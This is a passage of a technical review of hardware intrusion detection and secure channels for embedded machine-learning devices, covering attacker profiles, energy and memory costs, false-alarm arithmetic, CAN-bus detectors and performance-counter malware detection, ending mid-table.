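# Hardware intrusion detection and secure channels for embedded machine learning: what they stop, what they cost and where they fail

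## Small machine-learning devices, their attackers and their budgets

Edge AI is machine learning that runs on the device where the data arises, such as a camera, a heart monitor or a vibration sensor on a pump, rather than in a data centre. Its smallest form, TinyML, runs on microcontrollers, which are cheap single chips that hold a processor, memory and peripherals, often without a full operating system. Running the model locally saves bandwidth, shortens delays and keeps private data off the network. It also exposes the model to attackers, who may reach the device over a network or steal it.

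Engineers have proposed two groups of hardware-supported defences, intrusion detection and secure channels. Hardware-based intrusion detection uses circuits or sensors in or beside the chip to monitor network traffic, processor activity, supply voltage or power consumption, and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Secure channels encrypt and authenticate messages so that anyone who intercepts them cannot read them or change them unnoticed. Both defences use energy, time and memory, which are all limited on a small device.

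### Three classes of device

According to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a typical microcontroller runs at 20 to 200 MHz and has tens to a few hundred kilobytes of RAM and at most a few megabytes of flash, the permanent memory that holds the program and model. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2022) tested four boards of this kind, with clock speeds of 64 to 216 MHz, 128 to 384 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash each. Such chips draw the milliwatts or microwatts that surveys usually quote only if they sleep most of the time. Measurements in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (Yadav, 2026) imply that an ESP32-S3, a common Wi-Fi microcontroller, draws about 250 mW while it classifies an image.

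A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Designers measure its size in lookup tables, which each compute a small logic function, and flip-flops, which each store one bit. Rahman, Rakhshan and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of the Heart*, fitted a network that labels the phases of a heartbeat into 2,861 lookup tables of a Lattice iCE40UP5K, a chip with 128 kB of main memory. At 24 MHz, the design draws 8.55 mW and takes 95.5 ms per inference, or about 0.8 mJ. Other "small" FPGAs draw much more power. The network in *A Robust, Open-Source Framework for Spiking Neural Networks on Low-End FPGAs* (2025) runs at 100 MHz on a chip with 20,800 lookup tables and draws 0.381 W. The larger chip in *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) draws an estimated 0.617 W, mostly for its memory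 blocks, which is about seventy times the power of the heartbeat design.

Embedded Linux and GPU boards form the top class. *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026) separates them from microcontrollers by their memory-management unit, the circuit that lets an operating system such as Linux keep programs apart. They run at around a gigahertz or more and draw watts of sustained power. A Raspberry Pi has 0.5 to 1 GiB of RAM. Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator often paired with such a processor, draws about 2 W by itself (Somvanshi et al.). The boards' RAM is usually on separate chips, which weakens security because wires between chips are easier to probe than wires inside one. Bormann's vocabulary is becoming the common one. The IESG's *Document Action* (2026) approved it for publication by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

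### One inference, and where an attacker can interfere

The main model that Yadav put on the ESP32-S3 sorts pictures into six kinds of scene. In a hypothetical device where a camera feeds this model, code first shrinks each image to 96 by 96 pixels and converts it to 8-bit integers. The processor then reads the weights, which make up most of a 627 KB file, and computes one layer at a time, keeping intermediate values in about 224 KB of RAM. After 153 ms it has six scores. The scene with the highest score is the result, which the device acts on or sends to a server. The server occasionally sends back an update.

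Every step offers an opening:

- **Sensor data.** An attacker can show the camera an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Tampering with the conversion code has a similar effect. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, list one such attack with an 82% success rate on a set of 320 mobile apps.
- **Weights.** A thief can read them out of storage, or reconstruct them from a side channel, meaning information that leaks through power use, electromagnetic emission or timing. A saboteur can change them.
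- **Code.** Malicious software can take over the processor, and fault injection, a disturbance of the chip's voltage, clock or circuits, can make correct software compute wrongly.
- **Result.** Whoever controls the software after the model can replace a correct answer.
- **Update.** A forged update replaces model and code together.
- **Link.** Someone on the network can read or alter whatever the device sends in the clear.

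An attacker may also drain the battery while leaving every answer correct. Tsiatsikas and colleagues include an attack that drained 25% of the battery on a phone-class chip by making inference use more energy.

The review covers 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers. About a third of the attack papers concern adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers address them. The search may explain part of this gap, because its terms for defences included "obfuscation" and "trusted execution" but neither "robustness" nor "adversarial training". The gap also fits vendors' financial incentives, since half of the defence papers protect the model as intellectual property, and vendors lose money when a model is stolen.

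### Four attackers

Whether a device is secure depends on who is attacking it. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) defines four attacker profiles by their access and lists the relevant defences. Among those defences, authenticated boot starts only software with a valid signature. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of the processor that other software cannot read or change, and remote attestation is a signed statement by the device about the software it holds. To make side-channel measurements less useful, masking splits secret values into random shares, and hiding obscures the timing or power profile. A hardware-bound model computes correctly only on the chip that holds its key.

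| Profile | What the attacker can do | Defences that address it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, query access | Choose inputs and see the outputs that the device exposes by design | Some hardware-bound models | Copying the model's behaviour from its answers; adversarial examples |
| A2, software control | Control an application, driver or operating system outside the protected part | Authenticated boot and updates; TEE; protected FPGA configuration; attestation and monitoring; some hardware-bound models | Officially approved software may itself be malicious; attestation cannot guarantee later behaviour |
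| A3, device capture | Read storage, use debug ports, measure power or emissions, attempt limited fault injection | The same defences as for A2, though TEEs only in part; masking and hiding against some attacks | Physical resistance differs from chip to chip; masking is costly |
| A4, laboratory access | Also open the package and probe the circuits | None of these alone; needs a physical barrier with its own justification | Whatever the barrier does not cover |

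The profiles are not a strict ranking. Some fault attacks start from software, through the processor's power-management controls, so an A2 attacker can sometimes do what looks like A3 work. A person who holds the device does not automatically control its TEE. Oesch and colleagues also want every security claim to state the attacker's budget of queries, side-channel recordings, time, equipment and captured devices. They treat theft of the vendor's signing keys as a separate scenario because a thief with those keys can ship malware that every device accepts.

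None of the four attacker profiles in the table describes someone who merely sits on the network between device and server, which is the attacker a secure channel is meant to stop. The omission is easy to fix, but it matters because the threat is an ordinary one. Oesch and colleagues cite the security-camera company Verkada, where weak passwords, missing encryption and poor network controls let hackers access 150,000 live customer cameras in 2021 without opening a chip.

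### The units of cost

The first budget is energy, measured in joules per inference, per encrypted message or per opened connection. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers measure energy differently. Almeida, Beserra and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems*, found that the literature uses direct measurement, analytical estimates, estimates based on running time, and simulation, with little standardisation. Even direct measurements can differ, depending on whether they include the energy the board would have used while idle. Yadav's scene classifier used 38.6 mJ per inference in total, but only 16.3 mJ above idle. Reporting only the lower figure would make the classifier look more than twice as efficient.

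Added latency is the extra time before the result is available, and it is not a reliable measure of energy use. When Zhang and colleagues moved a small speech model from bare hardware to a full embedded operating system, running time rose only from 46.2 to 47.5 ms, but energy use rose from 5.1 to 8.4 mJ because the system kept unneeded peripherals running. Removing those peripherals reduced energy use to 5.6 mJ.

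A defence's use of RAM and flash has no noticeable effect until the defence no longer fits, and then the effect is large. Yadav's classifier left about 65 KB free in the largest memory block that the ESP32-S3 build allowed. The next larger model exceeded the limit by 15 KB and had to keep its working data in a slower external memory chip. Forcing the smaller model to do the same made it about 35% slower. A security library that needs 70 KB of that memory could therefore slow down every inference, even when the library is idle.

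Sources disagree about whether small devices can run secure channels at all. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, an earlier survey by Huckelberry and colleagues judged TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, computationally infeasible for TinyML. Bormann considers devices with about 50 KiB of RAM and 250 KiB of flash fundamentally capable of running most protocols that a notebook computer uses, and puts the limit for secure internet communication much lower, at devices with far less than 10 KiB of RAM. Every board that Zhang and colleagues tested has at least twice the memory of Bormann's capable class. A general verdict of "infeasible" therefore seems too strong for these boards, although the model and the protocol have to share that memory.

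Chip area matters for defences built as circuits. Designers measure it in lookup tables and flip-flops on an FPGA, and in square millimetres of silicon or equivalent logic gates on a custom chip. Oesch and colleagues cite neural-network circuits in which masking increased the product of area and delay 4.7 to 5.4 times.

The last overhead is the trusted computing base, all the code and hardware that must be correct for the protection to hold. Its size can be roughly measured in lines of code or kilobytes of program. The operating system in the speech experiment increased the program from 28 to 83 KB, and on a chip without memory isolation, an error anywhere in that code can defeat the other protections. The inference library is also part of the trusted base. Yadav found that an optimised routine from the chip's vendor wrote past the end of its memory buffer and crashed the board, and later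 found three more defects in the same library. The crash happened without an attacker, but stray memory writes are a common way to break into a system.

### Why average power decides battery life

A battery holds a fixed amount of energy, so its life is that energy divided by the average power drawn. Peaks matter to the designer of the power supply, and hardly at all to the calendar. For a device that performs several kinds of operation,

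average power = baseline power + E₁n₁ + E₂n₂ + …

where each E is the energy of one operation above the baseline and each n is how often it happens per second.

Yadav's figures show that idle power dominates when the chip stays awake. The ESP32-S3 drew about 146 mW while awake and idle, and running one inference a minute adds 16.3 mJ every 60 seconds, or an average of only 0.27 mW. If the chip sleeps between inferences, each one uses 38.6 mJ in total, and the average falls to 0.64 mW plus the power needed to sleep and wake up. Leaving out that overhead, sleeping cuts average power by a factor of more than 200. Slow chips can also use more energy per inference because they draw baseline power for longer. The RP2040, a cheaper microcontroller, drew only 15 mW above idle for this model, against 107 mW for the ESP32-S3, but it took twelve times as long and used 4.2 times as much energy in total.

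Defences differ in whether they run occasionally or continuously. Encryption runs only when the device communicates, so its energy use depends on how often that happens. Almeida and colleagues cite an estimate that sending 1 KB over 100 metres takes as much energy as nearly three million processor instructions, so the extra bytes a secure protocol sends can use more energy than the encryption itself. A detector that runs continuously adds to the device's baseline power draw. Even at 1 mW, it uses 86 J a day, while the model uses 56 J a day if it runs one inference a minute and the device sleeps in between. If the detector runs as software on the main processor and keeps it awake, the power needed for detection rises to the full 146 mW.

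### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Besides using power, detectors burden their operators with false alarms. Two rates describe a detector's quality. Recall, r, is the share of real attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless events that it flags. An event may be a network packet, a short window of processor activity or a single voltage reading. The operator wants to know the detector's precision, which is the probability that an alarm signals a real attack. Precision depends on r, f and the share p of all events that are attacks.

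Among N events there are pN attacks, and the detector flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N events are harmless, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that a detector catches a fraction r = 0.97 of attacks and flags a fraction f = 0.03 of harmless events, and that one event in 10,000 is an attack. A million events then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 97, and 999,900 harmless events, of which it flags 29,997. The precision is 97 / 30,094, or about 0.3%, so roughly one alarm in 310 is true.

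Better recall would barely help, because even a detector that caught every attack would produce only one true alarm in about 300. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the attack rate. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since this detector is right 97% of the time and one that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) therefore asks for the detection and false-positive rates of the same detector, at the same threshold and on the same data, and warns against assuming that benchmark rates will hold in real deployments.

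Axelsson worked out this arithmetic for intrusion detection, and practice supports it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Precision depends a good deal on what counts as an attack, because another 27% of the alerts were failed attempts and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason.

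Unlike a security centre, a sensor on a pump has no staff to review alarms, so its response must be automatic. The usual responses are drastic: resetting the chip, erasing the keys or cutting the device off from the network. Oesch and colleagues point out that interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack, and that an attacker who learns to trigger the alarm can use it to shut the device down. At the rates in the example, a detector that checks ten times a second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

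## Detecting attacks in network traffic on the device

An attacker without physical access to the device has to reach it by sending messages, so many designers put a detector where the messages come in. The device receives a packet or, on a vehicle bus, a shorter message called a frame. Software or a circuit computes features, which are numbers that describe the packet, and a classifier uses them to label the packet as normal or as an attack. The device then passes the packet on, drops it or reports it.

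### From packet to verdict

Viegas, Santin and colleagues, in *Towards an Energy-Efficient Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection Engine for Embedded Systems*, computed 50 features for every packet, harmless or not. They read 27 of these, such as the flag that opens a connection, directly from the packet's header. The other 23 summarise recent traffic, such as the number of bytes a client sent to a server in the past two seconds, so the detector has to keep running totals. Choosing features for low energy use as well as accuracy saved up to 93% of the energy.

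Classifiers that learn from labelled attacks tend to miss attacks that nobody has recorded. Anomaly detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever deviates from it. They can catch new attacks but usually raise more false alarms.

*Empowering IoT Security* (Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on an ESP32, a Wi-Fi microcontroller from the same family as the chip that ran Yadav's scene classifier. The device sent sensor readings to a server while an attacker flooded it with packets or intercepted its connection. The model's features included each packet's direction, protocol and length, but excluded addresses and ports to keep the model from memorising one network. A fixed rule first caught malformed packets and abnormal packet rates, so the model did not have to classify these easy cases. When the model detected an attack, the board lit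 an LED.

The board drew 0.355 W in normal operation, 0.630 W with the rule running and 0.930 W with both rule and model. The rule, which is there partly to save power, accounts for almost half of the increase. Every incoming packet creates work for the detector, so an attacker could hold the board at 2.6 times its normal power with a steady flood. In one test, detection took up so much processor time during a flood that the device stopped sending its own readings. Ieropoulos and colleagues solved this by moving the detector to the chip's second core, which most microcontrollers do not have.

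Other detectors examine the radio signal instead of the packets. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a jamming classifier with 1,362 parameters that runs on an ESP32-C6 in under 17 KiB of RAM, which would fit in the space that Yadav's classifier left free. One inference takes 16.7 ms or 9.4 ms, depending on the software library.

### Software, processor core or separate circuit

A designer can run the detector as software on the main processor, or build it into the processor core or a separate circuit on the same chip. *Comparison Between In-core Hardware IDS, Off-core Hardware IDS and Software IDS* (Li, El Bouazzati and colleagues, 2025) compares the same detector built all three ways. The test device was a sensor node with a 50 MHz processor on an FPGA and a LoRa radio, which is slow but long-range. The detector checks signal strength for jamming and uses two processor event counts to find packets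 that corrupt memory. All three versions run the same model and detect attacks equally well, so they differ only in the resources they use.

| Placement | Added lookup tables | Added flip-flops | Added program size | Clock cycles per packet | Energy per packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | – | 112,028 | 1.05 mJ |
| Software | 1.72% | 1.99% | 1,566 bytes | 133,215 | 1.25 mJ |
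| Inside the core | 10.06% | 7.34% | 118 bytes | 112,457 | 1.06 mJ |
| Separate circuit | 12.06% | 7.75% | 342 bytes | 113,099 | 1.06 mJ |

The software version adds some logic too, because all three versions need the event counters. The energy figures come from a simple calculation:

energy per packet = power × clock cycles / clock frequency

The software version uses 0.470 W × 133,215 / 50,000,000 per second, or 1.25 mJ. The hardware versions use 1.06 mJ, so software uses 0.19 mJ (17.92%) more.

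That percentage understates the difference in energy use between the detectors, because most of the energy goes into handling the packet, which the node has to do anyway. Subtracting the energy used by a node without a detector leaves about 0.2 mJ for software, 10 µJ for the separate circuit and 4 µJ for the unit in the core. The software detector adds 21,187 cycles, of which the two detection checks take only 1,261. The rest go into collecting data and controlling the process.

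The calculation favours hardware because Li and colleagues used the same design-tool estimate of 470 mW for every version, which assumes that the extra logic draws no additional power. This matters for a node that is mostly idle. If one packet arrives every ten seconds, saving 0.19 mJ per packet reduces average power by only 19 µW. If the extra circuit draws more than that while idle, software would use less energy overall.

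Changing the core also requires access to the processor's design, which vendors of closed designs, such as Arm, rarely give. A separate circuit doesn't require that access and needs only slightly more logic. Software is the easiest option to update.

Hardware has a larger advantage for a neural network. *Reconfigurable Edge Hardware for Intelligent IDS* (Foudhaili, Nechi and colleagues, 2024) compares a small network run as a dedicated circuit with the same network run as software on a processor built from the same FPGA's logic. The circuit classified 1.17 million packets a second at 3.8 µJ each, while the processor classified 203,000 a second at 11.5 µJ each. The processor's speed seems too high, so the real gap is probably wider. The network needs 2,944 multiplications per packet, and a core that completes at most one per cycle at 100 MHz could classify only about 34,000 packets a second.

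Viegas and colleagues found a larger gap, with hardware using 5.7% as much energy as software. However, they ran the software on an Intel Atom board with 4 GB of memory, so their result is weak evidence about microcontrollers.

### SecCAN, a detector inside the bus controller

The control units in a car exchange messages, called frames, over a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. Each frame carries up to eight bytes of data and an identifier that indicates what the message is about. Every unit receives every frame, and the protocol has no way to check who sent it. An attacker who takes over the entertainment system can therefore send false messages about the engine.

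Detectors normally start after the bus controller has received a whole frame and passed it to the processor. *SecCAN* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2025) moves detection into the controller. Its circuit copies each message's identifier and data as they arrive and feeds them, together with those of the previous message, to a neural network with layers of 64, 32 and 1 neurons. While the network runs, the controller receives the rest of the frame and checks it for transmission errors, then attaches the network's result to the message.

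SecCAN cautiously leaves the decision to drop a message to the processor's software. An earlier system, iForest, sends an error signal that cancels a suspicious frame for every unit on the bus. In published tests, about 5% of the frames it flagged were genuine, and cancelling those could disable a critical function.

The detector must classify each frame before the frame ends. Khandelwal and Shreejith calculate that, at the top bus speed of 1 Mbit/s, it has 37.376 µs after the last data byte. It takes 36.5 µs, which leaves a margin of 14 ticks of its 16 MHz clock. The margin exists only because the 37.376 µs window runs to the end of the protocol's error flags, since the checksum, acknowledgement and end-of-frame fields take only about 25 µs.

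Khandelwal and Shreejith tested SecCAN on two public datasets of real car traffic with injected attacks. On the Car Hacking dataset, it misclassified 11 of 150,000 messages (99.993% accuracy). The attacks were floods of high-priority frames that block the bus, and fuzzing, or sending random messages. On the Survival Analysis dataset, it misclassified 25 of 75,000 messages (99.966% accuracy). It did worst on that dataset's fuzzing attack, where it missed 0.5% of the malicious messages.

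Processing each message takes 73.7 µJ, measured on the power rails of a ZCU104, a development board with a large FPGA and several Arm processor cores. A production chip may use a different amount. The energy averages about 2 W over the 36.5 µs that the network runs. On a busy bus carrying around 2,000 messages a second, average power would be 0.15 W if the circuit drew nothing between messages, but FPGAs also draw power when idle.

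SecCAN's detector takes up 29.5% of all the lookup tables on this large FPGA. The paper describes the added logic as less than 30% of lookup tables "compared to a standard CAN controller", which is easy to misread. SecCAN needs 68,888 tables, about 78 times the 887 that the controller needs alone and more than three times the capacity of the 20,800-table "low-end" FPGA that ran the spiking network. Most of the tables serve as small memories, because the design lays out the whole network in parallel to meet its deadline at a low clock speed.

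### Cheaper models and what they lose

Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026), in *Deep Defence on Wheels*, combined two detectors on the same type of FPGA. One, trained on labelled attacks, classifies each frame by its identifier and data. The other is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal input. It receives blocks of 100 identifiers and raises an alarm when its reconstruction differs too much from the original. The device reports an attack if either detector does, so a false alarm from either one causes a false report.

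In *Intrusion Detection on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices with Hardware-Aware ML and DL*, Diab, Chehade and colleagues (2025) set limits of 300 KB of flash, 50 KB of RAM and 1.5 million operations per classification, then searched for the most accurate models for internet traffic within those limits. They tested the models on a Raspberry Pi 3 B+, not a microcontroller.

| Detector | Memory or logic | Time | Energy | Result on its own test data |
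|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCAN | 68,888 lookup tables | 36.5 µs per message | 73.7 µJ | 99.97–99.99% accuracy |
| Dual design, labelled attacks | 40,902 lookup tables | 0.25 ms per message | 0.8 mJ | 99.90–99.998% accuracy |
| Dual design, autoencoder | 39,956 lookup tables | 0.42 ms per 100 messages | 1.1 mJ | F1 score 95.0–99.8% |
| LightGBM (trees) | 75 KB flash, 1.1 KB RAM | 27 ms | 6.75 mJ | 95.3% accuracy, 15 classes |
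| XGBoost (trees) | 267 KB flash, 0.5 KB RAM | 22 ms | 5.5 mJ | 95.1% accuracy, 15 classes |
| Random forest (trees) | 211 KB flash, 4.6 KB RAM | 70 ms | 22.75 mJ | 94.1% accuracy, 15 classes |
| Convolutional network | 190 KB flash, 6.9 KB RAM | 300 ms | 82.5 mJ | 96.7% accuracy, 15 classes |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. The accuracies of the car and internet designs are not comparable, because naming one of 14 attack types is harder than detecting a flood. The energy figures are not comparable either, because Diab and colleagues subtracted the 2.5 W that the Raspberry Pi draws when idle. Including it raises the LightGBM figure from 6.75 to 74 mJ.

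Quantisation, one of the two main ways to reduce the hardware and energy a network needs, stores its numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight takes an eighth of the space of a 32-bit one, and the circuit that multiplies it is much smaller. Using too few bits reduces accuracy. An earlier 2-bit design by Khandelwal and Shreejith needs only 3,999 lookup tables and 0.23 mJ, but it misclassified about one message in 1,200. The labelled-attack detector in the dual design uses 8-bit weights and 6-bit intermediate values, and it misclassified one message in 56,000 on the Car Hacking dataset.

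Quantisation also reduces recall more for some attacks than for others. When Khandelwal and Shreejith quantised the autoencoder for one car, its recall did not change for floods or fuzzing, but it fell from 96.8% to 94.2% for the "malfunction" attack, which resembles normal traffic more closely. They also had to set the alarm threshold again because quantisation changed the reconstruction errors.

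Decision trees save work by replacing multiplication with comparisons, such as whether a packet is longer than a certain length. LightGBM and XGBoost combine many small trees. LightGBM needs at most 1,200 comparisons per verdict, while the convolutional network needs 839,000 arithmetic operations. Yet LightGBM is only 11 times as fast, and it is 1.5 percentage points less accurate. It takes 27 ms per verdict, or nearly 38 million clock cycles on the Raspberry Pi's processor, so almost all the time must be spent on something other than comparisons, presumably software overhead. The same trees might run much faster than one would expect from these figures if they were compiled directly for a microcontroller.

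Trees do not always save memory, since they grow with the number of classes. LightGBM needs 5 KB to separate attacks from harmless traffic and 75 KB to tell all 15 classes apart. On the ESP32, the decision tree reached an F1 score of 99%, compared with 96% for the neural network, but Ieropoulos and colleagues put the tree's size at roughly ten times the network's 26 KB.

### Why laboratory results look so good

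Even the best detector in the table would raise false alarms often enough to be a nuisance in a car. On the Car Hacking dataset, the labelled-attack detector in the dual design flagged 7 of 502,591 harmless messages. At 2,000 messages a second, that is a false alarm about every 36 seconds.

The false-alarm rate on the road is unknown and may be worse, because Khandelwal and Shreejith's harmless examples apparently came from a car that was not being driven. They drew their messages from the dataset's attack recordings. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data & Introduction of the ROAD Dataset* (2020) decoded the car's signals and found that nobody was driving during those recordings, although somebody was driving in the attack-free one. The guide calls the dataset unsuitable for testing.

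The attacks are also easy to recognise. The flood in this dataset repeats the identifier 0000 every 0.3 ms, which a single comparison would catch. Checking identifiers against a list of those the car normally uses should catch most of the fuzzing, since the fuzzing uses random identifiers. Near-perfect scores on such attacks do not show that a neural network is necessary.

A skilled attacker would choose a masquerade, silencing the real sender and then imitating its identifier and timing. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) cites a review of 42 detection systems in which 86% of the works focused on injected messages and only 7% on masquerades, although more recent work has begun to address masquerades. If a masquerading unit sends a plausible value, its frame is identical to a legitimate one, so a detector that examines frames one at a time cannot distinguish them.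 A detector would have to compare the value with other signals or measure the sender's electrical characteristics. SecCAN and the dual design were tested only on injected messages.

Results also vary between cars. Khandelwal and Shreejith trained the labelled-attack detector separately for three cars, and its recall for fuzzing was 99.98%, 100% and 92.2%. They attribute the lowest figure to a shortage of data for that car. Koltai and colleagues ran five detection methods on seven datasets and found that performance can vary significantly between datasets. They also found that a widely cited paper appeared to have swapped its counts of correctly identified attacks and correctly identified harmless messages, which inflated its results. Its authors confirmed the inconsistency.

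Internet datasets raise similar doubts. In the one that Diab and colleagues used, four standard methods had already separated attacks from harmless traffic with at least 99.98% accuracy. When every method succeeds, the dataset probably contains an easy clue that may not exist in real traffic. Ieropoulos and colleagues recorded their own data, but only from one device for 24 hours. Their published script waits up to nine hours between attacks, about four and a half on average, so it would have launched only around six.

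### New attacks, changing traffic and encryption

The autoencoder in the dual design is meant to catch attacks absent from the training data. It learned only from normal traffic, and Khandelwal and Shreejith chose the lowest alarm threshold that produced no false alarms on 150 blocks of normal messages. For one car, it missed 29 of 1,226 blocks containing attacks and raised no false alarms. For another, it missed 17 of 936 and flagged 27 of 1,504 harmless blocks. At 2,000 messages a second, the second car would have a false alarm about every three seconds.

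These floods, fuzzing attacks and malfunction messages were new to the model but of a familiar kind. The autoencoder also receives only identifiers, so a new attack that changes the data but keeps the normal identifier sequence may evade both detectors. Khandelwal and Shreejith acknowledge this gap.

Normal traffic also changes, for example when a software update adds a new message or the owner connects the device to a different server, and an anomaly detector may flag these changes. Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem as concept drift in *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*. They propose updating models through federated learning, in which devices train locally and share model changes instead of their data. According to Foudhaili and colleagues, software on a processor only needs recompiling to be updated, while a dedicated circuit needs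 a new hardware design unless its designer included a way to load new weights. The most energy-efficient detectors may therefore be the slowest to adapt.

Encrypted data looks random, so a detector that examines it on the wire cannot use features based on its meaning. Diab and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using only header fields and traffic counts, but their detector cannot find an attack hidden in the content of an otherwise normal packet. A detector on the device can do better than one in a router, because software can examine each message after decryption. SecCAN would lack this advantage because it sits in the controller and receives the data before any software could decrypt it.

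### Attacks on the model that leave no trace in traffic

A traffic detector cannot detect attacks that add nothing to the device's incoming traffic, such as adversarial examples shown to a camera, weights read from a stolen device, voltage faults and eavesdropping on the radio link.

Other attacks use the network but look legitimate. An attacker who copies a model by collecting its answers sends valid queries, and only their number or pattern might be unusual. An update signed with a stolen vendor key looks genuine. Code that exploits a software bug can arrive in a packet with an ordinary header, though once it runs, it changes the sequence of instructions the processor executes.

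## Detecting malicious code from processor event counts

A device can count events inside its processor to look for malicious code that a traffic detector has missed. A hardware performance counter is a register that counts a chosen type of low-level event, such as completed instructions, cache misses or mispredicted branches. Chip designers added these counters to help programmers find slow code. A malware detector reads them at regular intervals and passes the counts to a classifier, which labels the running program as harmless or malicious.

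### Many events, few counters

*Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) lists 196 countable events for Intel's Skylake processors and 130 for AMD's Bulldozer, but these chips have only four and six registers, respectively, to count them. Software can rotate the registers among more events, but then each event goes uncounted part of the time and the totals become estimates. In the laboratory, researchers can run a program again to count more events. Patel, Sasan and Homayoun (2017), in *Analyzing Hardware Based Malware Detectors*, ran every program six times to collect 44 events in batches of up to eight. On a live device the attack runs once, so the designer has to choose in advance which events to count.

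*HPCCFA* (2026) distinguishes deterministic counters, such as completed instructions and taken branches, from non-deterministic ones, such as cache hits and misses, which can differ each time the same code runs. A detector can compare a deterministic count with an exact expected value, but it needs statistics to assess a non-deterministic one.

The designer also has to choose how often to read the counters. In *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters*, Demme, Maycock and colleagues (2013) read them every 25,000 clock cycles on an Arm chip, but classifying each reading separately produced too many false alarms. They instead pooled all the readings from a thread or an application, which makes the classification more reliable but delays it.

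### A decision tree on two counters

Suppose that a detector on a 1 GHz processor counts memory stores and mispredicted branches over windows of 10 ms, and that its designer has 16 labelled windows, eight harmless and eight malicious. The training algorithm tries thresholds on both counters and keeps the one that separates the two classes best. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. If a fraction q of the group is malicious, the entropy in bits is

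H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

Entropy is 1 for an even mixture of the two classes and 0 for a group of one class. Suppose the best threshold is 2,000,000 stores. The six windows above it are all malicious, so their entropy is 0. Two of the ten windows below it are malicious, so the malicious fraction q is 0.2 and the entropy H is 0.72. The average entropy, weighted by group size, falls from 1 before the split to (6 × 0 + 10 × 0.72) / 16 = 0.45 after it.

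The algorithm then splits the lower group at 30,000 mispredicted branches. Three windows lie above this threshold, two of them malicious, and the seven below are all harmless. The finished tree has three outcomes:

- More than 2,000,000 stores: malicious.
- Otherwise, more than 30,000 mispredictions: malicious.
- Otherwise: harmless.

A new window with 1,400,000 stores and 41,000 mispredictions stays below the first threshold but exceeds the second, so the tree labels it malicious. On its training data, the tree correctly labels all eight malicious windows and mislabels one of the eight harmless ones. It would probably do worse on new programs.

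As a circuit, this tree needs two stored thresholds, two comparators and a little logic to combine their outputs. A linear classifier instead multiplies each count by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a single threshold.

### What a microcontroller can count

Most studies of these detectors used Linux computers or Android boards, but microcontrollers often have fewer counters. *A Centralized Performance Monitoring Architecture for Heterogeneous Multicore SoCs* (Jafri, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the counters of RISC-V, an open processor architecture that some microcontrollers use. RISC-V extensions define one counter each for clock cycles, elapsed time and completed instructions, and 29 more for events that the chip's designer chooses. The specification does not require counters to raise an interrupt when they overflow, so software may have to check them repeatedly.

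Arm's Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller core, has an optional debugging unit with a 32-bit cycle counter and five 8-bit counters that track things such as cycles spent asleep or waiting for memory. The 8-bit counters wrap around after 256 counts, and none of them counts branches or cache misses. Engineers who design their own chip can add the counters they need with little extra circuitry. The event counters in the sensor node that Li and colleagues built take up less than 2% of its logic.

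On a phone, the detector has to pick out malicious programs from many separate ones, but a microcontroller usually runs a single program from the vendor, and injected code runs inside it. The closest case in the study by Demme and colleagues is the rootkit, which hides an intruder by intercepting the normal operation of other programs. Their classifiers did worse on two Linux rootkits than on Android malware because a rootkit changes the counts only slightly.

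A fixed program has a narrow range of normal behaviour. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (2014) explored detectors that learn only normal counts, and a later system, ConFirm, compares counts with expected values to find modified firmware. This approach should suit monitoring a small neural network, which typically executes nearly the same instructions for every input. A noticeable change in the number of completed instructions per inference probably has a cause other than the input.

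### 144 detectors compared

Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of classifiers and numbers of counters in *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*. They recorded 16 events on a Linux computer and assembled 3,700 harmless and 3,700 malicious samples, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. They trained 18 types of classifier on 16, 8, 4 and 2 counters, for a total of 72 detectors. For 4 counters and for 2 counters, they also built two ensembles of each type, which added another 72.

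An ensemble combines the votes of several classifiers. Bagging trains each classifier on a different random sample of the data and gives them equal votes. AdaBoost trains them one after another, emphasizing the samples that earlier ones got wrong, and gives better classifiers more weight.

| Classifier | 16 counters | 8 counters | 4 counters | 4, better ensemble | 2 counters | 2, better ensemble |
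|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.3% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
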